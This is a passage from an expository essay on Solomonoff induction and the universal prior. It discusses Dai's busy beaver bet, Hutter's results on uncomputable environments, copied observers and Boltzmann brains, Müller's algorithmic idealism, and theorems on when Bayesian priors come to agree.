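A realist could give the box a positive prior by reserving 1% of the probability for it and giving the other 99% to M, though this works for only one kind of box. To cover every such world, a realist could try measuring program length on a machine with a halting box built in. But that machine has its own halting problem, which the built-in box can't solve, and a universe with a box that solves it still gets a prior of zero.

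In 2009 Dai gave a more general argument based on Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words" seems to define that number in fewer than twenty words. For any precisely defined prior P over whole numbers, let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below some tiny threshold. If the threshold is easy to write down, x has a short description. A prior that favours everything with a short description should give x a much higher probability than P does, so no precisely defined P is fully universal.

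Demski at first suspected that x was ill-defined. Dai answered that x is well defined whenever P is, so the argument defeats any particular candidate someone proposes. Demski accepted this, though he expected that a good solution to the older paradoxes of self-reference would also apply here. Yudkowsky's reading avoids the problem because it only requires the prior to compete with computable forecasters.

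### The busy beaver bet

Good forecasts may not be enough for good decisions. When Yudkowsky asked for a case without an adversary, Dai answered with a bet about busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n internal states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape. Aaronson (2021) explains in *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* that BB(n) grows faster than any computable function. If a program could calculate BB(n), we could solve the halting problem for any n-state machine on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop.

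BB(1) through BB(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. BB(5) is 47,176,870, and BB(6) has far too many digits to write out.

Dai's sequence consists of runs of 1s with a single 0 after each. The runs have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, so the sequence begins with one 1, a 0, six 1s, a 0, 107 1s and another 0. In each round, the player bets on the next bit:

- a bet on 1 pays 2^(−100), whatever the bit is
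- a bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0, and nothing otherwise

To maximise expected winnings, a player should bet on 0 only when its probability is above 2^(−100).

A human who knows how the sequence works always bets on 1 after the first few rounds. If he bet on 0 throughout the run of length BB(8), he would win 1 at the end but give up BB(8) ÷ 2^100, which is vastly more. He can't calculate where the run ends, but he can prove that always betting on 1 pays better than always betting on 0.

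Suppose the Solomonoff bettor has just seen the run of length BB(16) end. Every program that still fits the data must contain enough information to produce all the runs so far, so this part of their length cancels when we compare them. One of these programs prints only 1s from now on, and another prints a 0 after twice as many 1s as in the last run. If the instruction to print that 0 takes 20 extra bits, a 0 at that point has a probability of roughly 2^(−20), far above 2^(−100). The bettor therefore bets on 0 and gets nothing, while the human collects his 2^(−100). The same happens at other positions that are easy to describe from the last run, such as four more than three times the square of its length.

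One participant in 2010 wondered whether the bettor would break even by also predicting the real 0s. It may do so early on. A program can specify where a run ends by including the rules of the machine that runs for that long. These rules take about 83 bits for a machine with 8 states and 195 bits for one with 16. The bettor might therefore win at the end of the BB(8) run, but later numbers take much more than 100 bits to describe, so it will bet on 1 when those 0s arrive.

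There are fewer than 2^100 programs shorter than 100 bits, so Dai reckons that the false bets cost less than 1 in total during any one run. But the false bets start again after every 0, and Dai concludes that the human gets ahead without limit.

He didn't prove this. Hutter proved that M gives the wrong bit in round i a probability of at least 2^(−K(i)), up to a constant factor. If the constant isn't too small, this guarantees some false bets, but only finitely many, because only finitely many round numbers have a K below 100. For the bets to continue forever, M must keep giving a high enough probability to a 0 at positions that are simple only in relation to the data, such as twice the last busy beaver number. Dai's argument doesn't rule out that this probability falls below 2^(−100) after enough runs without a 0 in such a position.

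The bet works because the predictor gives 0 too high a probability soon after the previous 0. Dai's earlier example used the opposite mistake, which concerns the probability that another 0 will ever appear. As a run of 1s continues, the predictor's estimate of this probability approaches zero, since the program that prints 1s forever keeps gaining weight. The human's estimate stays high, because he concludes that the next busy beaver number is larger than he expected.

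### How the scoring rule decides the winner

The earlier bound on log loss applies to every sequence, including this one. So if Dai is right, the predictor keeps losing money to a human even though the human's numerical forecasts can never beat its own by more than a fixed number of bits. *Does Solomonoff always win* explains how this can happen by comparing three games, to which Dai's bet can be added as a fourth.

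| Game | How far a computable human can get ahead |
|---|---|
| Each player's score is the log of the probability given to the actual bit | By a fixed amount |
| Each player bets part of a pot of money at even odds and can't go into debt | By a fixed factor |
| Each player wins or loses $1 on every guess | Without limit |
| Dai's busy beaver bet | Without limit, if his argument works |

The pot of money is the log score in another form. Suppose you think the next bit has a 75% chance of being 1. You can bet half your money on 1, which leaves you with 1.5 times as much if the bit is 1 and 0.5 times if it is 0. These are twice the probabilities you gave to the two outcomes. If you bet this way every time, after n rounds your money has been multiplied by 2^n times the probability you gave to the whole string. If your forecasting method has a weight of 2^(−10) in the universal prior, the predictor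 always has at least 1/1,024 as much money as you do.

In Dai's bet, the prizes stay the same size however rich the players are, and small mistakes can add up forever. Giving a probability of 2^(−20) to a 0 that doesn't appear adds about a millionth of a bit to the predictor's log loss. The human's policy makes sense only if he gives 0 a probability below 2^(−100) in every round, including the rounds where a 0 does appear, and each of those would add more than 100 bits to his log loss.

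An agent can avoid this by weighting strategies by their winnings. "Always bet on 1" is a very short program, so the agent would include it from the start. One commenter on *Does Solomonoff always win* claimed that such a method does about as well, on average, as the best computable strategy if the payoffs in each round are bounded and the agent can choose at random. If this is right, an agent could match the human's winnings without any beliefs about busy beavers.

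### Predictions in symbols

Dai thought that the human's beliefs mattered too. The human believes that the probability of a 1 in round i equals the i-th bit of the busy beaver sequence, which is a definite number even though he can't calculate it. In another of Dai's examples, someone is offered a bet that pays BB(101) if an outcome happens, and he gives that outcome a probability of 1/BB(100). He can decide to take the bet without knowing either number, because BB(101) is larger than BB(100).

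Dai argued in 2010 that people who are allowed to write their predictions in symbols like these can predict better than the Solomonoff predictor. This is true by log loss, because the human's symbolic forecast gives every actual bit a probability of 1 and so has zero loss, while the predictor's losses at the 0s grow without limit. The bound doesn't apply because no program can turn the human's forecasts into numbers.

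But someone who predicts that the next bit will be "whatever it turns out to be" is never wrong either. The human's forecast has more content than this because it refers to a mathematical object that exists independently of the data, but he can't use it to find out in which round to expect a 0. He bets using a theorem about how fast the numbers grow. A commenter on *Does Solomonoff always win* also pointed out that we could give the predictor the same notation. A mixture of all the distributions definable in that notation would again lose to any of them by at most a constant.

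Demski suggested treating such beliefs as incompletely specified probabilities, about which a reasoner can prove only some facts, but found it hard to see how they would lead to action. Dai replied that a person can sometimes prove that one option has a higher expected utility than another without calculating either. He admitted that in other cases neither option is provably better, and that he had no theory of what to do then.

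### Objections to the bet

One participant in 2010 objected that the human has privileged knowledge, because he knows from the start that the sequence consists of busy beaver numbers and AIXI doesn't. Dai answered that defenders of the universal prior usually claim that it does as well in the long run as any computable agent, including agents with privileged knowledge. His example was meant to refute the extension of this claim to uncomputable environments, so the objection doesn't help people who make the extended claim. Dai agreed that it is a deep problem how anyone could come to believe, without being told, that a sequence consists of busy beaver numbers.

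The same participant argued that sequences that only look like this one are more likely. A human who sees a few 0s and then an enormous run of 1s may claim to have found the busy beaver numbers, when the run will end at some huge computable number minus his telephone number. AIXI does badly in one improbable universe because its design has to cover all universes.

This objection is stronger, because missing one real 0 is as bad as making 2^100 false bets. The human's policy is therefore worse than the predictor's if there is even a modest chance that the next 0 will come at one of the simple positions. Dai proposed adding a rule to AIXI that puts some weight on busy beavers when no short computable rule explains a series of growing numbers. He first wrote that this would surely be an improvement across all uncomputable universes, then took back the word "surely".

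In 2009, Yudkowsky suggested that an agent with good probabilities should generally make good decisions, except in unusually hostile environments. *Does Solomonoff always win* objects that showing such environments are rare requires a prior that includes uncomputable universes. Dai's version of Berry's paradox suggests that no satisfactory prior of this kind exists.

### Hutter's result on non-computable environments

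Hutter thinks that we can safely ignore uncomputable environments, but he also claims that the universal predictor does well in them, and even better than standard methods. He proves this for log loss. Let μ be the true source of the data, computable or not, and let ξ be any computable forecaster:

expected extra loss of M relative to μ ≤ expected extra loss of ξ relative to μ + K(ξ) + a constant

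The losses here are in bits, and the inequality follows from domination.

For example, suppose the probability that a coin lands heads is a number whose digits no program can generate. This coin is not among the computable sources in the mixture, but Laplace's rule is computable and estimates the coin's bias from the tosses. If the bias is fairly close to one half, the rule is expected to lose about 10 bits more over a million tosses than someone who knows the exact probability. M loses at most a fixed number of bits more than the rule, so its average extra loss per toss also shrinks towards zero.

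Hutter means that M does better than methods like Laplace's rule, which spread their prior over a continuous range of possibilities. The extra loss of these methods keeps growing slowly, even when the true probability is a simple number such as one half. M's extra loss stays below a fixed limit for every computable probability, and when the probability is uncomputable, M does worse than these methods by at most a constant.

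The theorem guarantees good forecasts only where some computable forecaster makes them. The binary digits of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a random program will stop, are an extreme case. No computable forecaster beats coin-tossing on them by more than a constant, and M loses about one bit per digit. A commenter on *Does Solomonoff always win* observed that a human with a halting box could calculate the digits exactly. But if the predictor sees the box's answers too, it can learn to do the same. Suppose someone asks the box a question before each digit appears, and the answer reveals that digit. A very short program can predict the digit by copying the answer, so M will soon predict the digits almost perfectly. M will still lose about a bit on each of the box's answers, but a human who hasn't yet heard the answer can't predict it either.

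## Copied observers and the gap between facts and expectations

The readings of the universal prior can also disagree about fully computable worlds that contain several copies of one observer. A program can list everything that will happen to every copy, but someone about to enter a copying machine could read the whole list and still not know what to expect.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this problem famous with an imaginary teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records your body and brain in full detail and destroys them, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica. People who think of this as a fast way to travel expect to wake up on Mars. In another version, the scanner leaves you alive but damages your heart, so you will soon die while the replica lives on. The same thing happens on Mars in both versions, but in the second it is much less clear that the replica's survival should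 comfort you.

Parfit thought that the question "Am I about to die?" may have no answer here. In his view, a person is just a brain, a body and a series of experiences, so there is no further fact about which of the two is you. He thought what matters is psychological continuity, which the replica has. But suppose the machine builds two replicas, one of which will wake up in a blue room and the other in a green room. Even if you agree with Parfit, you may want to know how strongly to expect the blue room.

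### Restriction A

Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, discuss a case like this in which a machine duplicates an agent called Freya in her sleep. One copy wakes up in a blue room and the other in a green room. Classical physics can predict what each copy will see, but it gives no probability for what Freya will see. The physical description contains one Freya before the duplication and two afterwards, so nothing in it stands for "the colour Freya sees".

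Repeating the experiment doesn't help. Suppose a man called Wigner goes through the machine ten times, along with all his copies, and each keeps a record of the colours he has seen. There will be 1,024 Wigners with 1,024 different records. One has seen only green, and 252 have seen each colour five times. The average share of green across all the records is one half if we count every Wigner equally, but we were trying to find out whether to count them equally.

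Jones and Müller call the general problem Restriction A. Under this restriction, a theory doesn't provide a joint probability distribution for all the agents' observations in some experiments, even given a complete description of the experiment. *Algorithmic Idealism* explains that the restriction can apply to a single observer, and that it also applies to four observers together in a quantum thought experiment. Jones and Müller argue that it arises only where no outside observer could record everything the agents see. Otherwise, someone could repeat the experiment and collect the missing statistics.

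The philosopher Adam Elga's principle of indifference would fill the gap for Freya. Under this principle, she should give each copy the same probability of being her, so she should expect blue with probability 1/2. Physics doesn't imply this principle, and adding it creates a new difficulty when the number of copies depends on chance.

Suppose Freya and Wigner fall asleep in a laboratory and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine copies Freya but not Wigner. Everyone then wakes up and can pay 66 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. To see who should buy one, imagine the experiment takes place in 1,000 identical laboratories and half the coins land heads.

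| | Number who wake after heads | Number who wake after tails | Total result if they all buy a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freyas | 1,000 | 500 | +$10 |
| Wigners | 500 | 500 | −$160 |

By indifference, each Freya gives heads a probability of 2/3 and each Wigner gives it 1/2. Telling a Freya before the toss that she is in laboratory 412 shouldn't change this, because the procedure is the same in every laboratory. So the same probabilities should apply if there is only one laboratory. But then Freya and Wigner have the same information about the same coin, and she sees heads exactly when he does, so a joint distribution would have to give both events the same probability. The disagreement grows with the number of copies made after heads. If there are 99 Freyas after heads, each should be 99% sure of heads while Wigner stays at 50%.

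Jones and Müller prove that we must give up at least one of three assumptions. The first is indifference. The second is that learning which copy she is shouldn't change Freya's expectations here. The third is that if you know someone with the same theory and information is nearly certain of something, you should be too. Giving up the third seems less strange if the question is "Will I find myself in a world where the coin shows heads?", because "I" refers to a different person depending on who asks.

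### Copying the copy

Dai raised a related problem for UDASSA, the theory that weights observer-moments by the universal prior. A machine copies you, and an hour later it copies the copy. This leaves three people: the original, the copy, and the copy's copy. Suppose all three are equally easy to specify. The table shows two ways to work out how strongly you should expect to be each of them.

| | After the first copying | At the end, by absolute weight | At the end, by splitting at each step |
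|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The copy | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| The copy's copy | does not exist yet | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The three final observer-moments each get an absolute weight of 1/3, because they are equally easy to specify. The other method follows you through time and divides your expectation at each copying. The first copying gives half to the original and half to the copy. The second copying involves only the copy, so the original keeps its half and the copy's half is split in two, leaving 1/4 for each.

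The original's share of the absolute weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3 during an hour in which nothing happens to it. If these shares were one person's chances, the original would need a 1/3 chance of turning into one of the other two during that hour.

The choice of method can affect what you do. Suppose all three people will have a painful hour at the end, and before the first copying you can buy painkillers either for the original or for the other two. If you care only about your own future pain, absolute weights make helping the other two better, by 2/3 to 1/3. Splitting at each step makes the two options equally good.

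UDASSA gives a distribution over observer-moments. Dai concluded that this isn't the kind of probability our brains are built to use, which is a distribution over our own future experiences, and he saw no good way to convert one into the other. In what he called the pure version of the theory, there is no such thing as remaining yourself or becoming your copy. You just make choices using the weights of all the observer-moments, without linking them together.

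A defender can accept this and say that we don't need anticipation. The feeling that there must be an answer comes from a life in which nobody has copied us, so it may be a poor guide when somebody does. This is close to Parfit's view.

Another possible defence is to divide each weight by the total, as before, and to count as candidates all the observer-moments at a given future time that remember the present one. Each person at the end then gets 1/3. But expectations for different times no longer combine in the usual way. You have a 1/2 chance of being the original after the first copying, and the original is certain to remain the original. Multiplying these chances gives 1/2, yet your chance of being the original at the end is 1/3. The defender can answer that multiplying assumes a single person who persists throughout, which copying calls into question. This answer is consistent, but it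 supports Dai's point, because the rule for linking moments comes from the defender and not from the universal prior.

Müller's algorithmic idealism avoids this because it starts with the chance of observing y next given the memory x, which is proportional to M(xy) ÷ M(x). When the copies go on to see random-looking data of the same length, this roughly agrees with indifference. It can differ greatly in other cases, because the chance depends on what the copies see and only indirectly on how many there are. If the original will read twenty zeros and the other two will read random-looking twenty-digit numbers, you should expect the zeros much more strongly, although there is still only one original.

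### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms when particles come together by chance in the right arrangement. It may have detailed false memories, for example of thirty years on Earth. A Boltzmann brain is so unlikely to form that we would never expect to find one nearby, but some cosmological models imply a universe so large that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, perhaps by 10^100 to 1.

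Many cosmologists would like to reject such models. One argument is that in a universe like this you would probably be a Boltzmann brain, and would soon either fall apart or see hot radiation where the night sky should be. You see the usual sky, so the model is probably false. The physicist Sean Carroll prefers a different argument. If the model gives you reason to think you are a Boltzmann brain, then your knowledge of physics is an accident, and you have no reason to trust the model.

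Jones and Müller point out that both arguments need the premise that you should expect to see what a Boltzmann brain sees. Cosmology can at most give the number of brains of each kind. Turning these numbers into an expectation requires something like a principle of indifference, which doesn't work if there are infinitely many copies.

The choice of rule determines whether a normal sky counts as evidence against the model. Suppose you give the model a 50% chance of being true. Under indifference, your chance of seeing a normal sky tonight if the model is true is about 10^(−100), so seeing one all but rules the model out. If your rule makes you expect a normal sky whether or not the model is true, seeing one leaves you at 50%.

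*Algorithmic Idealism* defends a rule of the latter kind. The ordinary brain and the Boltzmann brains all encode the same self state, and for Müller you are that state, so asking which of them you are is a mistake. The state contains many records of an orderly world, so by induction you should expect the order to continue. The number of Boltzmann brains doesn't appear in the formula, so you should never bet on being one, however many there are.

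Jones and Müller's short explanation is that random radiation has little to do with your earlier data, which makes M(xy) ÷ M(x) small. But a small probability for one continuation isn't enough to rule out noise, because any particular record of 1,000 coin tosses has a tiny probability too, and we aren't surprised to see one. We have to compare the total probability of all the noisy continuations with that of all the ordinary ones. The noisy ones still have less, because a program that switches to random bits tonight needs extra instructions, as with the sky that turns green. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, the chance of noise is about one in a million billion.

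Someone could object that M also includes programs that compute the whole universe and then output what a Boltzmann brain sees, and that there are 10^100 Boltzmann brains. Anyone who reads the universal prior as a prior over worlds would naturally have the same worry. But if a program specifies an observer by coordinates, the weights of all possible locations add up to at most one. Suppose each location has a 2^(−10,000) chance of containing a Boltzmann brain with exactly your memories, which is probably far too generous. On average, all these brains together get at most 2^(−10,000) of the universe's weight, even if the universe is infinite. If it takes 300 bits to specify the ordinary brain's location, that brain alone gets 2^(−300).

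A realist who gives less probability to observers whose locations take longer to describe can therefore agree with Müller about tonight's sky, if ordinary brains are in places that are fairly easy to describe, such as the early part of the universe's history. A realist who divides each universe's probability equally among its observers will expect hot radiation instead.

A plain predictor, which only forecasts one stream of data, uses the same formula as Müller and also predicts a normal sky. But this is only a forecast, and if every one of these brains ran the predictor on the same memories, almost all of the forecasts would be wrong. The predictor loses about 50 bits when the noise begins, which is within the bound on log loss.

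For Müller, the formula is a law about what will happen to you, so he has to explain the Boltzmann brains that do see noise. He calls them "probabilistic changelings", meaning bodies that encode someone's self state but whose futures are likely to be quite different from that person's own. He accepts that a changeling can be conscious and can remember the person's past as its own. This is perhaps the hardest part of the theory to believe, since 10^100 beings could correctly report that things did not go as they expected from the law.

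A normal sky tonight doesn't settle which rule is right. If we already knew that Boltzmann brains dominate the universe, a normal sky would be strong evidence for Müller's rule over indifference. But a defender of indifference will take it as evidence that Boltzmann brains don't dominate. No observation could distinguish Müller's rule from the plain predictor, because both assign the same probabilities to everything an observer might see.

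### Simulations that someone switches off

Suppose a computer on your desk is simulating a world with simple laws, in which intelligent beings have evolved. Nothing from outside affects the simulation. You have been watching one of the beings, Charlie, and now you switch the computer off. Most people would say that if Charlie was conscious, you have killed her.

*Algorithmic Idealism* denies this. Induction can recover the laws of Charlie's world from her self state, as it could from Bob's, and switching off the computer doesn't change what induction predicts from that state. So she will go on experiencing her world. Müller compares a closed simulation to a movie rather than a zoo, because destroying a movie does nothing to its characters.

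He admits that there is one tiny effect. Some of the programs that predict Charlie's experiences compute our world and then find the computer on your desk, and these no longer predict that she will continue. If it takes 500 bits to specify her world directly, 1,000 bits to specify ours, and another 200 to find the computer, the programs that go through our world have only about 2^(−700) times the weight of those that compute hers directly.

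In this theory, you can lose Charlie by interfering with the simulation, but not by turning it off. In Müller's example, you place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. Her self state hasn't changed yet, so she will probably go on experiencing a world without the rabbit, and the astonished being on your screen is someone else.

Müller uses similar reasoning to reject a common argument that we probably live in a simulation because simulated beings may greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. He holds that the numbers are irrelevant, and that we shouldn't expect the Moon to vanish and a programmer to appear in its place. If the simulation is closed and accurate, he sees no real difference between living in it and living in the world it simulates.

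The argument about Charlie depends heavily on Müller's postulate that one self state is always followed by another. Induction determines what Charlie experiences next, but the postulate assumes that she experiences something. Someone who thinks experience requires a working brain or computer can reject the postulate without giving up any prediction that other people can check.

The postulate isn't limited to simulations, so it also seems to apply to ordinary deaths. Müller says he can't make definite claims about death until he has a model that allows forgetting. His advice to the dying patient who hopes to wake up in a simulation is to "be hopeful", but he warns that she is unlikely to wake up in a complicated paradise designed for her needs, because specifying it would take a long program.

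UDASSA may also make switching off a simulation a matter of degree. Christiano argued that a simulation on a computer two atoms thick counts for twice as much as one on a computer one atom thick, because each layer provides another way to specify it. Dai asked whether a person simulated on the thicker computer should then be indifferent between moving to the thinner one and letting a coin toss decide whether the simulation is shut down. Both options halve the expected weight of the person's future moments, but most of us would much rather move.

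A plain predictor given Charlie's data would forecast another ordinary moment in her world. If no more data arrive, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Like AIXI with the anvil, the predictor cannot represent the difference between Charlie's survival and her death.

On the world reading, the answer depends on which worlds exist. If ours is the only one, Charlie's experiences end when you switch off the computer, even though her evidence overwhelmingly favours a world with no computer outside it. If all computable universes exist, as Schmidhuber supposes, then another program computes her world directly, and someone with all her memories lives on there. Whether that person is Charlie is Parfit's question again.

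We could not tell which of these answers is right, because we would see only a blank screen. Charlie would not notice the shutdown whether or not she survived it. We could write in her sky that we will switch off the computer at noon, but then the simulation would no longer be closed, and Müller's argument would not apply to it in the same way. Even if she did experience the afternoon, she might conclude that we had changed our minds, and she would have no way to tell us.

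## When shared evidence makes different priors agree

The other dispute of 2010 was whether experience makes an agent's original prior unimportant. The defender of swamping, the view that it does, attributed convergence to updating and thought that a large set of priors would converge as long as they avoided probabilities of zero and one. An objector asked for a proof and asked in what sense the set was large.

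Statisticians had been studying the question since the 1950s. They proved theorems that support the defender for some pairs of priors and the objector for others, and they identified the conditions that separate the two cases.

### Two priors for one coin

Suppose Maria and Tom watch a coin whose bias they don't know. Maria thinks every bias is equally likely. Tom has handled many coins and expects this one to be close to fair. We can describe both of them with Beta priors, a family of priors over a coin's bias that have two positive numbers, a and b, as settings. An online lecture, QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, gives the forecast of an agent with such a prior after n tosses and k heads:

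probability that the next toss is heads = (k + a) ÷ (n + a + b)

The two settings therefore work like counts of heads and tails from earlier tosses. Maria's prior is Beta(1, 1), which gives Laplace's rule. Tom's is Beta(50, 50), as if he had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails.

| Heads so far | Maria's forecast | Tom's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| none in 0 tosses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
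| 700 in 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 7,000 in 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

After 100 tosses, Tom's imaginary tosses count as much as the real ones. After 10,000 they make up only 1% of his total.

The defender was right about these two people, because their forecasts approach each other however the coin lands. After n tosses, the gap between the forecasts is 49 × (the difference between the numbers of heads and tails) ÷ ((n + 2)(n + 100)), which is always less than 49 ÷ (n + 100). After 10,000 tosses, it is below half a percentage point for every possible sequence.

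People with different priors can come to nearly agree about the next coin toss while still disagreeing about other events. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior, who starts by giving heads a probability of 1/9, and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior, who starts at 8/9. They watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. But they still differ by 23 percentage points on the probability that the long-run share of heads is above a certain value near 0.64. Each of them can estimate that share only to within about 0.02, so even a small difference between their estimates has a considerable effect on this probability.

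The total variation distance between two agents' probabilities is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is zero if they agree about everything and one if they disagree as much as possible. For the sceptic and the optimist, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses, so they would need about 340,000 tosses to bring it below 0.01.

### A prior that never learns

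A third person, Lena, starts with the prior mentioned earlier, which gives every string of length N a probability of 2^(−N). When Maria and Tom have both reached 0.70, she is still at 0.50, although she has seen the same tosses and used the same rule.

Maria's and Lena's priors could both reasonably be called uniform. Maria spreads her probability evenly over the coin's possible biases, while Lena spreads hers evenly over strings. We can see the difference after three tosses.

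| | Probability of HHH | Probability of HHT | Forecast of heads after HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1/4 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| Lena | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Maria's prior favours strings in which one side of the coin comes up more often, so she takes two heads as evidence that a third will follow. Bayes' rule only divides one entry by the sum of both. The objector in 2010 asked why we shouldn't just use some equivalent of maximum entropy, the principle of spreading probability as evenly as the known facts allow. If we apply it to strings and know no facts, we get Lena's prior.

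The defender could answer that Lena is less open-minded than she looks. Her prior is the same as that of someone certain the coin is fair, so she gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads being 0.7. She still gives every finite string of tosses a positive probability, because no finite number of tosses can establish a long-run share.

We can't repair the claim by forbidding zeros for events in the infinite future too, because no prior can obey that rule. At most ten infinite sequences can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so we could put all the sequences with positive probability in a numbered list. No numbered list contains every infinite sequence, so every prior gives some sequences probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out that extreme probabilities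 are unavoidable for this reason. What matters is therefore whether two agents give probability zero to the same events.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published an early result on when shared evidence makes different priors agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem in 1962, and Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published another result in 1982. Savage and two colleagues wrote in 1963 that the approximate merging of different opinions is one reason people call empirical research objective.

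The theorem requires absolute continuity. An agent Q is absolutely continuous with respect to an agent P if Q gives probability zero to every event that P does. This means P hasn't ruled out anything that Q thinks has a chance of happening. As Nielsen and Stewart observe, the two can still disagree strongly, with one giving an event a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, but the condition fails if P gives an event zero and Q gives it one in a million.

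Suppose that the condition holds and that both agents observe the same endless stream of data. The theorem is then:

with probability 1 according to Q, the total variation distance between the two agents' posteriors shrinks to zero

If the condition also holds in the other direction, P also assigns probability 1 to their coming to agree. Maria and Tom satisfy the condition in both directions, but Maria and Lena satisfy it in neither, because Lena is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 1/2, and Maria gives that a probability of zero.

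It can also hold in one direction only. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* gives an example that we can adapt by adding another observer of the coin, Omar. He thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the coin is fair and a 3/4 chance that it lands heads a third of the time. He hasn't ruled out anything that Lena allows, so she is certain that he will come to share her view, but he gives this a probability of only 1/4.

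### Why absolute continuity brings agreement

The proof follows the ratio between the probabilities that the two agents gave to all the data so far:

R = Q's probability of the data ÷ P's probability of the data

Each new observation multiplies R by the probability Q gave it divided by the probability P gave it. Suppose R is now 2, and Q gives heads a probability of 3/4 while P gives it 1/2. R will rise to 3 after heads and fall to 1 after tails. Under P these outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value of R after the toss is still 2. R therefore behaves, under P, like a gambler's money in a fair game, and it can never go below zero.

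A quantity like this can't swing back and forth forever. If R kept moving between 1 and 2, a gambler could repeatedly buy at 1 and sell at 2, and expect an unlimited profit from a fair game, which is impossible. P is therefore certain that R will settle at some finite value. Q is certain of this too, because Q gives probability zero to everything that P gives probability zero. One can also show that Q is certain the value will be above zero. Once R has nearly settled, new observations hardly change it, so the two agents must give those observations nearly the same probability. The full proof extends this from the next observation to the whole future.

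R can settle at a value other than 1. For the sceptic and the optimist, with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, it settles at about 1/76. R permanently reflects the sceptic's much worse early forecasts, but from some point on the sceptic's forecasts are practically as good as the optimist's.

We can also compare Lena with someone who is certain that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the ratio by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, and each tail multiplies it by 0.6. Seven heads and three tails multiply it by about 2.3. If the coin has this bias, the ratio grows without limit, and nothing makes the forecasts converge.

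Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994 that the condition is also necessary. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, by Stewart and Nielsen, states this result beside the original theorem: if Q is certain that the two agents will merge in this sense, Q must already be absolutely continuous with respect to P. So both sides in 2010 were partly right. Experience removes differences in how likely two agents think things are, as the defender said, but only if their priors already agree well enough about what to rule out.

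QuantEcon points out that the theorem doesn't cover the simulated coin. The sceptic and the optimist are certain they will agree, except on events of probability zero, and both give zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 0.65. A different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, covers this case. With enough tosses, both agents' posteriors come close to the same bell curve around the observed share of heads.

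### How many priors meet the condition

Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, asked what happens if we draw priors at random. A prior over sequences amounts to a list of forecasts, one for each possible history. For three coin tosses, the list has seven entries: one for the first toss, two for the second and four for the third. For twenty tosses, it has more than a million.

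We can choose the forecast after each sequence of flips however we like and still have a coherent prior. For example, someone could forecast heads with probability 0.9 after two heads and 0.05 after three, and still follow Bayes' rule exactly. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that updating by itself places no restriction on what people learn from the past, and they write of its "inherent vacuity" in this setting.

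Suppose we draw an agent's prior at random by choosing each entry separately, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then let the agent watch data from any fixed random process. Miller and Sanchirico prove that, with probability 1, the agent has no chance of coming to agree with the true probabilities, even about just the next observation. They prove the same about two agents drawn this way coming to agree with each other. With probability 1, two such agents fail the condition in the most extreme way, with one certain of something to which the other gives probability zero.

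In one of their examples, each person in a population assigns heads a probability of 1/3 or 2/3 after each history, chosen by a separate fair coin flip. Any two people's forecasts will differ by 1/3 about half the time. Seeing more of the same data doesn't make their later forecasts more likely to match, because each choice is independent of the earlier ones.

This is the kind of answer the objector wanted. If "large" means likely to come up in a random draw of this sort, the set of priors that reach agreement is as small as possible.

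But the theorem applies only if, for each possible sequence, the population's forecasts meet at least one of two conditions. Either they don't bunch together around a single value as time passes, or they keep varying from person to person while forecasts at distant times become nearly independent. A population of people like Maria and Tom meets neither condition, because after many tosses all their forecasts are close to the observed share of heads. The theorem therefore leaves out populations in which everyone learns from frequencies, which are the ones the defender had in mind.

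The defender could say that real people resemble Maria and Tom because they share an evolutionary history and grow up in similar surroundings. That is plausible, but it is a claim about people and not about Bayes' rule. Miller and Sanchirico would welcome such a claim if evidence supported it, since they would prefer restrictions on belief that come from experiments on human behaviour. They object to economists who present absolute continuity as a harmless technical condition.

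### Evidence that increases disagreement

Two agents can also disagree more after learning the same thing. Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts before an election with four candidates, two from each party. Both experts then learn who won each party's primary.

| | Adams (party A) | Allen (party A) | Brown (party B) | Baker (party B) | Party A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, before | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
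| First expert, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second expert, before | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| Second expert, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The gap between the two experts' probabilities for party A doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, though neither has made a mistake. The first expert thinks party A has chosen its weaker candidate, and the second thinks it has chosen the strongest candidate in the race.

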